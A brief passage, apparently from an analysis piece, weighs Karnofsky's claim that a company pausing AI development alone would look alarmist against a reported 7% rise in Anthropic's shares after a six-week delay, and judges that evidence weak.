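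Karnofsky had argued that a company that paused alone would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when trading opened after the announcement. This is some evidence against his argument, but it is weak because it covers only one morning of trading and the delay was six weeks.
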